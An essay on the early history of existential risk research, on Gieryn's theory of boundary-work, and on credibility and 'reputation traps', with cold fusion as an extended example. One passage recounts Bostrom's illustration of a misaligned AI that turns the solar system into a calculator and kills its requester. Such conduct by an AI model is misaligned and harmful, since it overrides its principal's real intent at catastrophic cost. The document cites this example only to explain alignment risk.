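# Credibility and boundary drawing in early existential risk research

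## Early existential risk research and why it was hard to believe

Existential risk research is the study of dangers that could end the human species or permanently ruin its prospects. It developed between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s among a small group of philosophers, programmers and scientists. They wrote about asteroids, engineered viruses and nuclear war, but much of their work concerned technologies that nobody had built yet. By the mid-2010s, their main subject was advanced artificial intelligence.

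Early existential risk researchers struggled to be taken seriously. Credibility, the readiness of an audience to believe a speaker before checking the claim, matters most when the audience cannot check, as was usually the case here. So the researchers put real effort into how they appeared. They distanced themselves from science fiction, anything resembling panic and some of their own past associations, and they sought bases at old universities and the backing of famous scientists. This effort raises the questions of whether it won them the acceptance they wanted and how much it reduced their openness and the quality of their thinking.

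### The basic ideas

The standard definition of existential risk comes from *Existential Risks* (2002) by Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher who was then at Yale. He applied the term to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He reached this definition by sorting risks by how many people they affect and how badly they affect each one. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. The definition does not depend on how probable the risk is.

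Bostrom named four kinds of existential catastrophe, of which extinction is only the most obvious: "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out suddenly; "crunches", in which people live on but never develop into the "posthumanity" he hoped for; "shrieks", in which they reach only a small part of what would have been possible and desirable; and "whimpers", in which a posthuman civilisation slowly loses what made it valuable. A peaceful world whose technology stalled permanently would therefore count as an existential catastrophe, which is not what most people take the phrase to mean.

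Bostrom also meant "risk" subjectively. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have. Bostrom still counts the test as the first human-made existential risk, because nobody could be sure of that at the time.

A superintelligence is a machine or other mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultra-intelligent machine" in 1965. He expected it to set off an "intelligence explosion" of machines improving themselves, according to *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, the announcement of a proposed Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. AI alignment is the problem of getting such a system to pursue what people actually want. In 2002, Bostrom illustrated failure with a machine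 that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

Three overlapping movements supplied many of the field's people and, later, much of its money. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human biological limits. Effective altruism started in Oxford around 2009, and its members use evidence and arithmetic to try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The rationalist community formed around the blog Overcoming Bias (2006) and its offshoot LessWrong, whose readers study common errors in human reasoning and try to correct their own.

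### From mailing lists to Puerto Rico

- 1990s: Transhumanists met on email lists, above all that of the Extropians. Bostrom belonged to it. So did the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, as Ough (2025), in *The Misfit Prodigy*, recounts. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.
- 2000: Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The first aim was to speed up smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning it would be a problem, and most of the research turned to that, more than a decade before anyone used the word "alignment" for it, according to the institute, which since 2013 has gone by the name of Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI. Some histories put the founding in 2005, but Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence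 Research Institute* gives 27 July 2000, which agrees with MIRI's own account.
- 2002: Bostrom published *Existential Risks*. It was a "beefed-up" version of a talk he had given to futurists at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, as Bostrom, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, explained.
- 2003: Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, published *Our Final Century*, in which he put civilisation's chance of surviving the next hundred years at about half.
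- 2005: Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford with money from the computing entrepreneur James Martin.
- 2008: Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković brought out the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, and the FHI held a conference on the same subject. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, calls the conference a milestone in building an academic community. AI was one topic among several.
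- 2012: Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn launched the Cambridge centre (CSER) in November, before it had premises or long-term funding.
- 2014: Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. He had set out to write a book on existential risk in general, and the chapter on AI outgrew it.
- 2015: AI researchers and people worried about AI met in Puerto Rico, at a conference that the Future of Life Institute organised.

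### Three waves

Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, date the field from Bostrom's 2002 paper and divide the work since then into three "waves". The first, they say, rested on transhumanism and on total utilitarianism, the view that the best world is the one with the greatest sum of well-being. On this view, if the future could hold astronomical numbers of happy people, losing it would be worse than every war and plague in history. First-wave researchers studied causes of disaster one at a time and traced how each might kill everyone.

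The second wave came with effective altruism. It dropped the commitment to transhumanism but kept the emphasis on how enormous the future could be. It compared actions by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's worth multiplied by its probability, and favoured the action with the highest total. Its adherents ranked causes by importance, tractability and neglect, and the last two favoured AI safety over, say, climate change. Critics point out that if the future is large enough, even a minute reduction in risk outweighs saving huge numbers of people now. Some take that as a reason to reject the method.

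A third wave of researchers, with early signs in 2014, focuses less on single causes than on how societies become fragile. In their view, a modest shock can bring down an already vulnerable civilisation, so a list of spectacular hazards misses much of the danger. Their ethical views vary, and many do not think in terms of maximising future value.

Beard and Torres warn that the waves are not cohesive social groups or schools of thought. Many scholars passed through more than one without noticing a change of mind, and no wave replaced the one before. The two historians place themselves in the third wave, so when they write that most people would find the aims of the first absurd, they are describing a rival programme, though they may well be right. Their warning also applies to the field's public image. No single body ran existential risk research, and what looks from outside like the field's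 strategy may have been the habit of a few people at one or two institutes.

### Why the subject starts at a disadvantage

Insurers can price house fires because houses burn every day, but nobody can estimate the risk of human extinction that way. Bostrom argued in 2002 that people learned to manage epidemics and car accidents by experiencing many of them, whereas an existential disaster allows no second attempt. He added that people may fail to take such risks seriously simply because they have never witnessed such a disaster.

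The long record of survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that life on most Earth-like planets dies out before any intelligent species evolves. Observers would then exist only on the lucky exceptions, and all of them would see an unbroken record of survival. So people on Earth would see the same history whether their planet was safe or had merely been fortunate. Later work showed that the past can still provide some evidence about natural risks. In 2019, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards cause human extinction, with this selection problem in mind. But a limit on the risk from asteroids and volcanoes is not evidence about the risk from a machine that does not exist yet.

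Geologists once faced a milder form of the same problem. From the 1850s, the dominant view in their science was that global catastrophes do not happen and that apparent mass extinctions were gaps in the fossil record. Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs, but according to Beard and Torres, the debate shifted in their favour only in 1990, when the Chicxulub crater in Mexico was rediscovered. Someone who warned about superintelligence in 2002 had no comparable physical evidence to look for, and could not hope to be vindicated later, since nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction of extinction. A false alarm does not settle much either. Bostrom uses "risk" in a subjective sense, so the worry that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere still counts as reasonable even though the atmosphere did not ignite. This is a defensible way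 to think about decisions under uncertainty, but to a sceptic it can look like a claim that no event could count against.

Researchers had no past cases to count, so they had to speculate. Bostrom listed the "unavoidably interdisciplinary and speculative nature of the subject" among the likely reasons for its neglect. His direct method for estimating humanity's chances was to give each route to disaster a probability, add these up and subtract the total from one. The inputs are guesses about questions such as how much harder it is to build a worldwide defence against self-replicating nanorobots than to build the robots. He ranked the "bangs" in rough order of likelihood, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first and nuclear war second. The third was that we live in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off, which he ranked above both badly programmed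 superintelligence and engineered viruses. Bostrom knew that this might seem frivolous next to nuclear war, but he thought it would be dishonest to leave it out while his argument for it stood unrefuted. The choice was principled, but it probably made the paper harder to take seriously for a physicist or civil servant seeing it for the first time.

His indirect methods were even stranger to outsiders. The best known is the doomsday argument, which the philosopher John Leslie defended at length in the 1990s. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, and you are a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If the final total is 200 billion, your chance of being among the first 100 billion is one in two. If the total is 100 trillion, it is one in a thousand. Finding yourself this early therefore favours the shorter future by 500 to 1, before you weigh any other evidence. Treating yourself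 as a random draw is the contested step, and Bostrom himself argued that the conditions for applying the argument do not hold in our case. Beard and Torres report that people in the field widely accept this general kind of anthropic reasoning, but outsiders mostly do not.

Estimates from eminent scientists were no firmer. Beard and Torres judge Rees's fifty-fifty estimate to be of little scientific value, though they grant that it drew attention to the subject. Ord, Sandberg and Rafaela Hillerbrand later described a deeper difficulty with very small probabilities. If a physicist calculates a one in a billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the possibility of a mistake matters more than the calculated figure. This problem weakens confident reassurance at least as much as alarm, so the sceptics' position was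 weak too, though they were not the ones asking for money.

By 2002 the end of humanity had also long been a subject of religion and fiction. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) notes that what may be the oldest surviving story is a Mesopotamian flood myth, and that religious accounts of the end nearly always leave somebody alive, on Earth or in an afterlife. Fiction writers were perhaps the first to imagine humanity ending for good. Mary Shelley published *The Last Man*, about a plague, in 1826, and Samuel Butler wrote about self-improving machines displacing humanity in 1863. When Cambridge announced its centre, the news report *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) opened by asking whether clever computers might take over the world or whether that was "just the stuff of science fiction". Bostrom himself had given sceptics a respectable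 reason to ask this about a robot uprising when he warned of a "good-story bias", a tendency to overrate scenarios that make good stories and underrate dull ones.

An earlier generation had warned of human extinction despite these difficulties. Veterans of the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein signed a manifesto warning that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They had no past extinctions to count either. But some of those giving the warnings had helped to make the bomb, and the whole world knew about Hiroshima. Another signatory of the manifesto, Hermann Muller, had won a Nobel Prize for showing that radiation causes mutations.

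The people who warned about superintelligence had nothing comparable to point to. Bostrom had studied AI and computational neuroscience but worked as a philosopher. Yudkowsky had left high school to teach himself and had no academic post. Rees was a highly eminent scientist, but his field was cosmology. The University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future* begins by conceding that a philosopher, a software engineer and a scientist sound like the first line of a joke. Many AI practitioners doubted that there was any real science in AI safety, Sandberg recalls, and in the early 2010s this doubt was not unreasonable.

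Universities gave researchers little reason to study existential risk. Bostrom observed in 2013 that scholars had published far more papers on dung beetles than on human extinction. Academic funders, as Sandberg puts it, prefer research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline, and the FHI had none of these when it opened.

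## Boundary-work: what it is and how to recognise it

A university or funder can reject a subject without first defining science. School administrators include chemistry in the curriculum but not alchemy, and journal editors reject manuscripts as unscientific, although philosophers have never agreed on what makes something scientific. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn found this ironic and built his theory of boundary-work on it in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983).

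Gieryn starts from philosophers' failure to find a feature that all science has and nothing else does. Critics kept finding the proposed features in activities that nobody calls science, or finding working laboratories that lacked them. Yet people still draw the line, and scientists have a practical reason to care where, because jobs, grants and places in the curriculum depend on it. He proposed studying how scientists describe science to the public and politicians, instead of asking what science essentially is.

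Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for attributing chosen characteristics to science in order to set it apart from something called non-science. These characteristics can concern its methods, body of knowledge, values, practitioners, or how they organise their work. He compares the contrast to the use of a foil in fiction, where readers know Holmes better because they have met Watson.

### Tyndall against the clergy and the engineers

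John Tyndall lectured at the Royal Institution in London, where he had succeeded Michael Faraday as professor. Paid work in science was scarce in Victorian Britain. Tyndall wanted the public to support more of it, but two groups made this difficult.

The churches had power over schools and universities, and the clergy claimed some authority over nature. In a national emergency the government would ask the Church of England for a day of public prayer, as it did over a cattle plague in 1865 and cholera in 1866. When the Prince of Wales recovered from typhoid a few years later, clergymen credited prayer. Tyndall encouraged an experiment to test whether one hospital's death rate fell after the nation prayed for its patients. It never took place, but the proposal caused a furious row.

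Engineers were a different kind of obstacle. They had produced steam engines and telegraphs, and many had taught themselves their trade in the workshop. If technology did not need science, the public had little reason to pay for science.

When Tyndall argued against the clergy, he described science as useful and empirical. Scientists checked their theories against observable facts, and their discoveries improved people's material lives, whereas religion offered comfort and poetry. When he argued against the engineers, he said nearly the opposite. Scientists looked past the facts to unseen causes, and a science that stopped at useful facts would not deserve the name. Brewers, for example, knew from long experience which conditions produced good beer but not why, so they could not explain a sour batch. He also argued that science did not need a practical justification. He told an audience that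 people value Homer's *Iliad* as culture without asking what it is for, and that they should value science in the same way.

He needed both descriptions. As long as science meant profitable inventions, Gladstone's government could leave industrialists to pay for it. Oxford and Cambridge, which educated the country's elite, were also more likely to welcome science as a mental discipline than as a way to make money.

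Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith. Science really is both pure and applied, theoretical and empirical, so each description was accurate but incomplete. Sociologists had tended to explain ideologies either as a response to conflicting demands or as a way to gain advantage over others. Gieryn combined the two explanations. Real tensions within science make several descriptions possible, and a speaker's interests guide the choice among them. A speaker may therefore sincerely believe the description that suits those interests.

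It is harder to judge how much Tyndall's campaign achieved. Gieryn thinks it helped, and notes that by 1914 public money for civil research had reached £2 million, or 3.6 per cent of civil expenditure. But Tyndall had died in 1893, and many other things could explain the increase. He lost a direct contest with engineers. As scientific adviser to the Board of Trade on lighthouses, he wanted more fundamental research into how to light them. The engineers were content with what they knew, the board followed their advice, and Tyndall resigned in protest in 1882.

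### The Edinburgh anatomists against phrenology

Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that the size of an organ shows the strength of the faculty. They claimed to read character from the bumps on a person's skull. Until at least 1820, the leading phrenologists in Edinburgh, among them George Combe, had a popular reputation as legitimate scientists. The city's anatomists wanted to exclude them from science, and each side gave its own account of what science was.

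Combe and the anatomists disagreed about the scope of science. The anatomists argued that Combe's religious and political ambitions had corrupted his judgement, and that scientists should leave religious questions alone. Combe thought science could address those questions, and phrenologists even attributed piety to a brain organ for "veneration".

Both sides claimed to be empirical, but they also disagreed about evidence. Combe held that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. The philosopher William Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite. Combe answered that Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. Hamilton dismissed the whole subject as pseudoscience on these grounds.

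Finally, they disagreed about who should judge. Hamilton challenged Combe to produce one practising anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that most experts had already expressed contempt for it and could not be impartial. He told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, and he compared himself to Galileo.

Combe lost the dispute. He failed to get the chair of logic at Edinburgh University, and phrenologists could not use the lecture halls of the Edinburgh School of Arts or form a section of the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physiological psychologists later adopted some phrenological ideas without accepting Combe as a scientist. Gieryn observes that this kept the ideas without threatening the anatomists' authority and resources.

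### The National Academy and the Soviet Union

By 1982 American scientists had plenty of authority and public money, and their problem was keeping control of both. Members of the Reagan administration worried that open American research was helping to arm the Soviet Union. In August the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers scheduled for an optics conference in San Diego, partly because Soviet and East European scientists were attending. In September a National Academy of Sciences panel published a report on scientific communication and national security.

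The panel distinguished "basic" research, which universities do, from the technology that others make from it. It argued that basic research had contributed very little to Soviet strength and that the real leaks came through equipment purchases, espionage and illegal trade, so the government should leave university research open. But the panel also argued that America's technological lead rested on this same research, and hinted that Washington was not paying enough for it. Gieryn grants that the two arguments need not conflict, because basic knowledge can eventually lead to weapons. He was interested in how the panel sharpened the boundary to resist controls and blurred it to ask for money.

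### When people do it

Gieryn drew from these cases three occasions on which members of a profession are likely to turn to boundary-work:

- They want to expand their authority into territory that others claim. They then heighten the contrast with their rivals, as Tyndall did.
- They want to monopolise authority by excluding rivals who also claim to belong. They then use labels such as "pseudo" and "amateur", as the anatomists did with phrenology and cryobiologists later did with cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them.
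- They want to protect their autonomy. They then blame outsiders for the harmful uses of their work, as the Academy's panel did.

*Cultural Boundaries of Science* (Gieryn, 1998) later added more cases, including cold fusion and two debates in the US Congress about whether social science counts as science. Gieryn argued that science owes its authority less to what happens in laboratories than to what happens afterwards, when its claims reach courtrooms, boardrooms and living rooms. People there use "cultural maps" to decide whom to believe. He found no criterion for what counts as science that had stayed fixed through centuries of such disputes.

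People other than scientists also do boundary-work. In 2005 a Pennsylvania court heard a case about whether Dover's schools could bring intelligent design, the claim that life shows evidence of a designer, into science classes. The plaintiffs' lawyer defined science by data, laboratory work and testable hypotheses, while the school board's lawyer defined it by curiosity and a refusal to rule out unfashionable explanations, and appealed to the pioneers of quantum mechanics. The judge ruled that intelligent design was religion. Gieryn says in *Cultural Boundaries* (2008) that both lawyers were doing boundary-work.

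### Demarcation, quality control and credibility

Demarcation is the philosophical problem of finding a criterion that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper made the best-known proposal, that a theory is scientific only if some observation could show it to be false. Boudry (2013), in *Loki's Wager and Laudan's Error*, points out that Popper used this criterion for two purposes. In 1934 he used it to distinguish the empirical sciences from mathematics, logic and metaphysics, none of which he despised. Later he used it against psychoanalysis and some versions of Marxism. Boudry calls the sorting of respectable disciplines "territorial" demarcation and thinks it hardly matters. He calls the separation of science from pseudoscience "normative" and believes philosophers can make progress on it.

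The best-known attack on the whole project is Laudan's *The Demise of the Demarcation Problem* (1983), published in the same year as Gieryn's article. Laudan objected that Popper's criterion counts as science the claim that the Earth is six thousand years old, which is testable and has failed the test. A stricter rule, that science is whatever has passed many tests, includes the claim that Bacon did not write Shakespeare's plays, which nobody regards as science. Boudry replies that the Shakespeare example is a problem only for territorial demarcation, since someone who wants to exclude bad reasoning need not exclude good literary history. The reply seems right, though it leaves open which rule to adopt. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* (2008), philosophers still agree much more about particular cases than about general criteria.

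Boundary-work is something a person does in front of an audience, usually with something at stake, whereas a criterion for separating science from non-science is correct or incorrect whoever states it. Lawyers and scientists often do boundary-work by quoting Popper's criterion to discredit a rival, and the rival may deserve it. *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* (Bárdos and Tuboly, 2025) treats pseudoscience as a real and sometimes deadly problem, but accepts that scientists often use the label to win legitimacy and resources.

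Ordinary quality control also differs from boundary-work. A referee who rejects a paper because its statistics are wrong makes no claim about the nature of science, and the author can correct the mistake and resubmit. Hamilton did both in the phrenology dispute. He was checking a result when he tested the claim about the cerebellum, but he was drawing a boundary when he concluded that phrenology was not a science at all, and no correction to the measurements would have restored Combe's standing as a scientist.

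People draw boundaries in the hope of gaining credibility, but there are other ways to gain it. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar studied a laboratory that worked on brain peptides, and in *Laboratory Life* (1979) they describe credibility as a kind of capital. After ten years' work, one scientist, whom they call Dietrich, had fewer than eight citations a year and no awards. But he had chosen to train at Munich because it had more prestige than Bern, used that training to get a post, and become the leading expert on one enzyme. He then used a fellowship to join a much stronger laboratory, and German institutions soon offered him space, technicians and money. In Latour and Woolgar's account, scientists keep converting credibility from one form into another, from credentials into grants, grants into data, data into papers and papers back into credentials. They need not be cynical to do this, and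 may care only about the brain.

Colleagues also judged a claim together with the person who made it. One researcher was about to inject a rat with a peptide that an acquaintance had reported to be unusually active. He did not trust the acquaintance's work, so he bet that the injection would have no effect, and it had none.

Shapin (1995), in *Cordelia's Love*, treats credibility as a subject in its own right and warns against over-ambitious theories of how people achieve it. His title comes from *King Lear*, in which two daughters flatter their father while the third, Cordelia, tells him the truth and finds that this is not enough. The New York Review of Books sums up the essay's moral as "validity does not equal credibility". People who warned about superintelligence and believed their arguments were sound were in much the same position as Cordelia.

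### A test, and an example

Gieryn's cases suggest two questions for telling boundary-work from honest criticism. Do speakers change their standards when they face a different rival or audience? And do they hold their own side to the standards they apply to others?

Statements that differ in emphasis may still follow from a single principle, so one has to check for this before calling them inconsistent. A doctor who tells one patient to eat more and another to eat less is applying the same idea of a healthy weight to both. A standard can also stay the same and still serve the people who apply it. The anatomists insisted throughout that only trained people could judge claims about the brain, which left the decision with anatomists. For these reasons, the question about insiders usually yields better evidence.

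Following the same people over time also helps. Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, cite a study by Stine Grodal of how the boundaries of nanotechnology moved. At first, the groups that had entered the field early broadened its definition and brought in new members. Once the newcomers began to threaten their identity and resources, the early groups narrowed the definition and policed who belonged.

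Gieryn did not write about existential risk, so applying the test to its researchers is an illustration that goes beyond his evidence. If a journalist asks one of these researchers about killer robots in films, the natural answer is to stress technical rigour. Researchers define their terms, work out mechanisms and estimate probabilities, while screenwriters choose whatever makes a good plot. Bostrom's warning about good-story bias supports that answer. If the same researcher is talking to cautious scientists who find the subject too speculative, it makes more sense to stress breadth and a tolerance of speculation, a change of emphasis that closely resembles Tyndall's. The questions cross many disciplines and the data are thin, so a scientist who refuses to speculate will never address them. Bostrom argued along similar lines when he called the subject unavoidably speculative.

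Changing the emphasis to suit the audience isn't necessarily boundary-work, because both answers could follow from the principle that researchers should reason as carefully as the evidence allows about whatever matters most. By that standard, the screenwriters aren't careful enough and the cautious scientists choose the wrong subjects. How the researchers treat each other is a better test. If they dismiss a film because nobody has explained how the machine gets its power, they should be as hard on a colleague's scenario with the same gap. If they aren't, they are using the talk of rigour to keep outsiders out.

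Bostrom's list of dangers includes the possibility that we live in a simulation and it gets shut down. This is evidence in the researchers' favour, because a writer who cared only about looking respectable would have left it out.

The appeal to open-mindedness deserves more suspicion than the appeal to rigour. Combe used it to defend phrenology, as did the Dover school board's lawyer to defend intelligent design. Anyone whose idea has been rejected by experts can call them closed-minded. The accusation is sometimes true, but it is not evidence that the idea is right.

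### Does the concept explain too much?

The main objection to boundary-work is that the concept seems to fit any outcome, and so does not explain why one occurs rather than another. A win for the anatomists counts as successful boundary-work, and a loss for Tyndall in the argument over lighthouses counts as a failed attempt. Gieryn himself remarks in a footnote that boundary-work does not always succeed.

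Gieryn also describes the two sides of a dispute in the same terms, whichever is right. He insists that it is not the sociologist's job to decide what is really scientific. A critic would say this leaves out one obvious reason for phrenology's defeat, which is that bumps on the skull do not reveal character.

A good reply to the complaint about who is right is that describing how people argue for authority is a different task from finding out whether they deserve it, which requires evidence about skulls, fossils or machines. The anatomists had professional interests to protect and were also correct. Similarly, even if someone showed that existential risk researchers did a great deal of boundary-work, the danger they described might still be real.

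The complaint that the concept fits everything is harder to answer, though Gieryn's later work partly does so. He argues that boundary-work occurs only where credibility is in dispute, as in a courtroom. In a well-funded laboratory building at Stanford, he found scientists doing their research without needing to ask what science is. Observers could check his argument in other places and find it false. The answers to the two questions in the test can also be no in a particular case. But the theory does not predict who will win, or show that a boundary changed anybody's mind. To show that a boundary changed minds, one has to look at who got the posts, money and invitations afterwards, and then rule out other explanations. Gieryn's account of what Tyndall achieved omits this last step.

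## Reputation traps and borrowed standing

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn planned CSER, their Cambridge centre, partly to make its subjects more respectable. In spring 2012, while they were still working out what the centre might do, Price told Rees that people regarded some of the topics as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, but thought this was why the project mattered, since serious risks might be going unstudied only because they seemed flakey. Price (2022) recalls in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* that from then on the founders meant the centre to act as a "reputational counterweight". They would use the standing of Cambridge and their eminent supporters to bring neglected subjects in from the fringe and help find out which of them deserved attention.

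Personal standing had also helped to bring the founders together. Price met Tallinn by chance, and Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price was impressed that someone with a successful career in software believed this, and he introduced Tallinn to Rees, a former president of the Royal Society. By the time the University of Cambridge announced the plan for the centre, "luminaries" from science, law and policy were signing up as advisers. Price said in the announcement that there was no better place to give the subject "academic respectability", but newspapers still ran "Terminator" headlines about the centre.

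In 2015 the Templeton World Charity Foundation gave CSER a grant for a project called Managing Extreme Technological Risk. One of its five parts dealt with the culture of science. The applicants admitted that most fringe ideas had come to nothing and only a few had later won acceptance. They wrote that scientists usually identify the good ideas eventually, but that the delay could be extremely harmful when a catastrophe is possible. In April 2017 the centre held a workshop at Trinity College, Cambridge, on whether science should make special efforts to protect its "mavericks". The speakers included researchers on nanotechnology risk, AI risk, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and cold fusion, who described their experience of working on disreputable subjects.

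### The argument for protecting mavericks

Price calls a subject a "reputation trap" if it is so disreputable that anyone who examines it with an open mind loses standing. Outsiders stay away for fear of the taint. Insiders can't argue their way out, because nobody respectable will look at their evidence. His case for doing something about this has four steps:

1. Catastrophic risks from new technology are rare and unprecedented, so researchers have to consider many far-fetched possibilities to find the few real ones.
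2. Scientists who take an interest in a disreputable subject lose standing, so most of them keep away whatever the evidence.
3. Wrongly dismissing a real catastrophe costs far more than wasting some time on an imaginary one.
4. Scientists should therefore protect at least some of the people who investigate fringe possibilities.

For the step about the consequences of being wrong, Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who spoke at the 2017 workshop. The amount of evidence people demand depends on which mistake would be worse. Emergency room staff accept many false alarms about heart attacks so that they miss as few real ones as possible, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price's slogan for this is "high stakes/low bar", and he suggests that a one in twenty chance of being right is more than enough to earn a fringe idea serious attention.

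He thinks reputation serves most of science well, but he wants scientists to notice when they are relying on it instead of on evidence. He also wants them to stop using words like "crank" and "crackpot", which insult people without identifying their mistakes.

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, the philosopher Adrian Currie argues that career incentives also keep scientists away from strange ideas. He compares research to a search through a space of possible answers. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and guesses 9 is doing a "cold" search, which stays close to what they already expect. A "hot" search makes long jumps to answers the searcher would normally think unlikely.

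Following the philosopher Kyle Stanford, Currie gives three historical reasons why modern scientists mostly search cold. Once science became a profession, researchers depended on the approval of their colleagues. After the Second World War, they had to win grants from panels of colleagues, usually by promising definite results. Then laboratories grew so large that a leader who pursued an odd idea risked the careers of everybody who worked there. The scarcity of jobs is another strong reason to play safe. Currie cites an estimate that only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post.

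Cold searching suits many problems. Currie calls a field "well-adapted" when its standards and incentives fit the difficulties it faces, and he thinks existential risk research needs hot searching because its events have no precedents and cut across disciplines. He argues from incentives in general rather than measuring what scientists do, and he allows that there may be glaring exceptions. His work isn't independent support for Price, since he was at CSER, had Templeton funding and presented the paper at the 2017 workshop. But he adds the useful point, which Price doesn't make, that a group can explore widely even if every member is cautious, provided that they start from different places. If so, a funder could spread money across unlike teams without having to decide which mavericks deserve protection.

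### Cold fusion

Price's main example of a reputation trap is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, in a simple apparatus at about room temperature. They had loaded the metal palladium with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Many laboratories tried to repeat the result and failed. Most physicists dismissed the subject, though a small community kept working on it.

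Price's interest began in 2011, when a physicist friend joked about the number of laws of physics being broken in Italy. A team of respected physicists there had reported particles travelling faster than light. An engineer named Andrea Rossi, who had what Price calls "a somewhat chequered past", claimed that his "E-Cat" reactor produced useful amounts of heat by cold fusion. Price and his friend bet a dinner on which claim was true. The friend chose the particles because respected physicists had reported them. Price chose Rossi's reactor because faster-than-light particles would overturn relativity, whereas cold fusion required only an undiscovered way to release energy that physicists agree is there. The faster-than-light result soon proved wrong and was traced to a loose optical lead.

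Rossi's credibility lasted longer. In 2015 Price wrote hopefully about him in the magazine *Aeon*, citing two reports by Swedish and Italian physicists who had tested the device, a US patent, and a one-megawatt plant reportedly running in Florida. The plant finished a year-long test in 2016, and the appointed evaluator reported that it had produced many times the energy it consumed. Rossi's backer, Industrial Heat, wasn't convinced and withheld the $89 million that Rossi said it owed him. He sued, and they settled out of court in 2017. Price watched a demonstration of a newer version in Stockholm that November and was not impressed. By 2019 he accepted that there was evidence of dishonesty, especially in Rossi's dealings with Industrial Heat.

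Several critics of the *Aeon* article had also made bets with Price at long odds. He would win if, within three years, either Rossi or the Californian inventor Robert Godes produced evidence that their technology was more than 50 per cent likely to work. Price thought he had won on Godes, because a researcher at the laboratory SRI International had written three favourable reports on his reactors. The three judges, all physicists, decided in 2019 that neither inventor had met the standard. The judges were more open than some of Price's opponents to taking the field seriously.

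Some of the critics had links to the Silicon Valley rationalist community, whose members often complained that scientists dismissed superintelligence without studying the arguments. These critics gave cold fusion a probability well below Price's one in twenty. When he offered to introduce them to cold fusion researchers who lived nearby, they showed no interest. They may have been right about cold fusion, but they treated it much as scientists treated superintelligence.

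Google's search for cold fusion also became public in 2019. The company had been paying university teams to look for it since 2014, at a cost of about $10 million. The researchers reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of it, but they didn't rule it out because they couldn't create the conditions that its supporters consider most favourable. They also improved the instruments for measuring heat. Price had asked for roughly this kind of careful investigation, by people with enough standing to survive the embarrassment.

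Google's involvement also made the subject more respectable, even though its teams had found nothing. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory said that people had once considered such work "a career ender", and that the *Nature* paper had prompted his group to start. The European Union awarded two grants worth about €9.7 million in total, and its description of one of them mentioned Google's work. A respected institution's involvement can therefore improve a subject's standing without any change in the evidence for its main claim. This is a reason for caution about treating the respectability of AI risk as a sign that the arguments for it are good.

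Price himself became more confident. In 2022 he gave at least 80 per cent credence to the claims of Clean Planet, a Japanese company that said its devices produced heat by a similar process. He thought fraud vanishingly unlikely and gross error rather unlikely, and pointed to thirty years of other positive reports. He had reasoned similarly about Godes, but the judges had not accepted the argument.

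The biologist Jerry Coyne answered the *Aeon* article on his blog, in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015). He thought cold fusion had failed on the evidence, because scientists had rushed to replicate the 1989 result and couldn't, and nobody had detected the gamma rays that fusion should produce. Coyne also relayed the physicist Ethan Siegel's objections to the 2014 test of Rossi's device, which were that Rossi had helped insert the fuel, start the reactor, shut it down and remove the products, and that most of the supposedly independent testers had worked on his devices before.

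Coyne added that if cold fusion had any credibility left, there would be an "anti-reputation trap", because the first person to confirm it would win a Nobel Prize. This answers Price's proposal for a special prize better than it answers his complaint about incentives. Everyone who tries loses reputation, but only the person who succeeds wins the Nobel. A young physicist who sees a one in twenty chance of success should expect to damage their reputation and win nothing. The reply is also weaker for catastrophic risks, because someone whose warning prevents a disaster may be unable to prove that it did, whereas the discoverer of a new energy source can demonstrate it.

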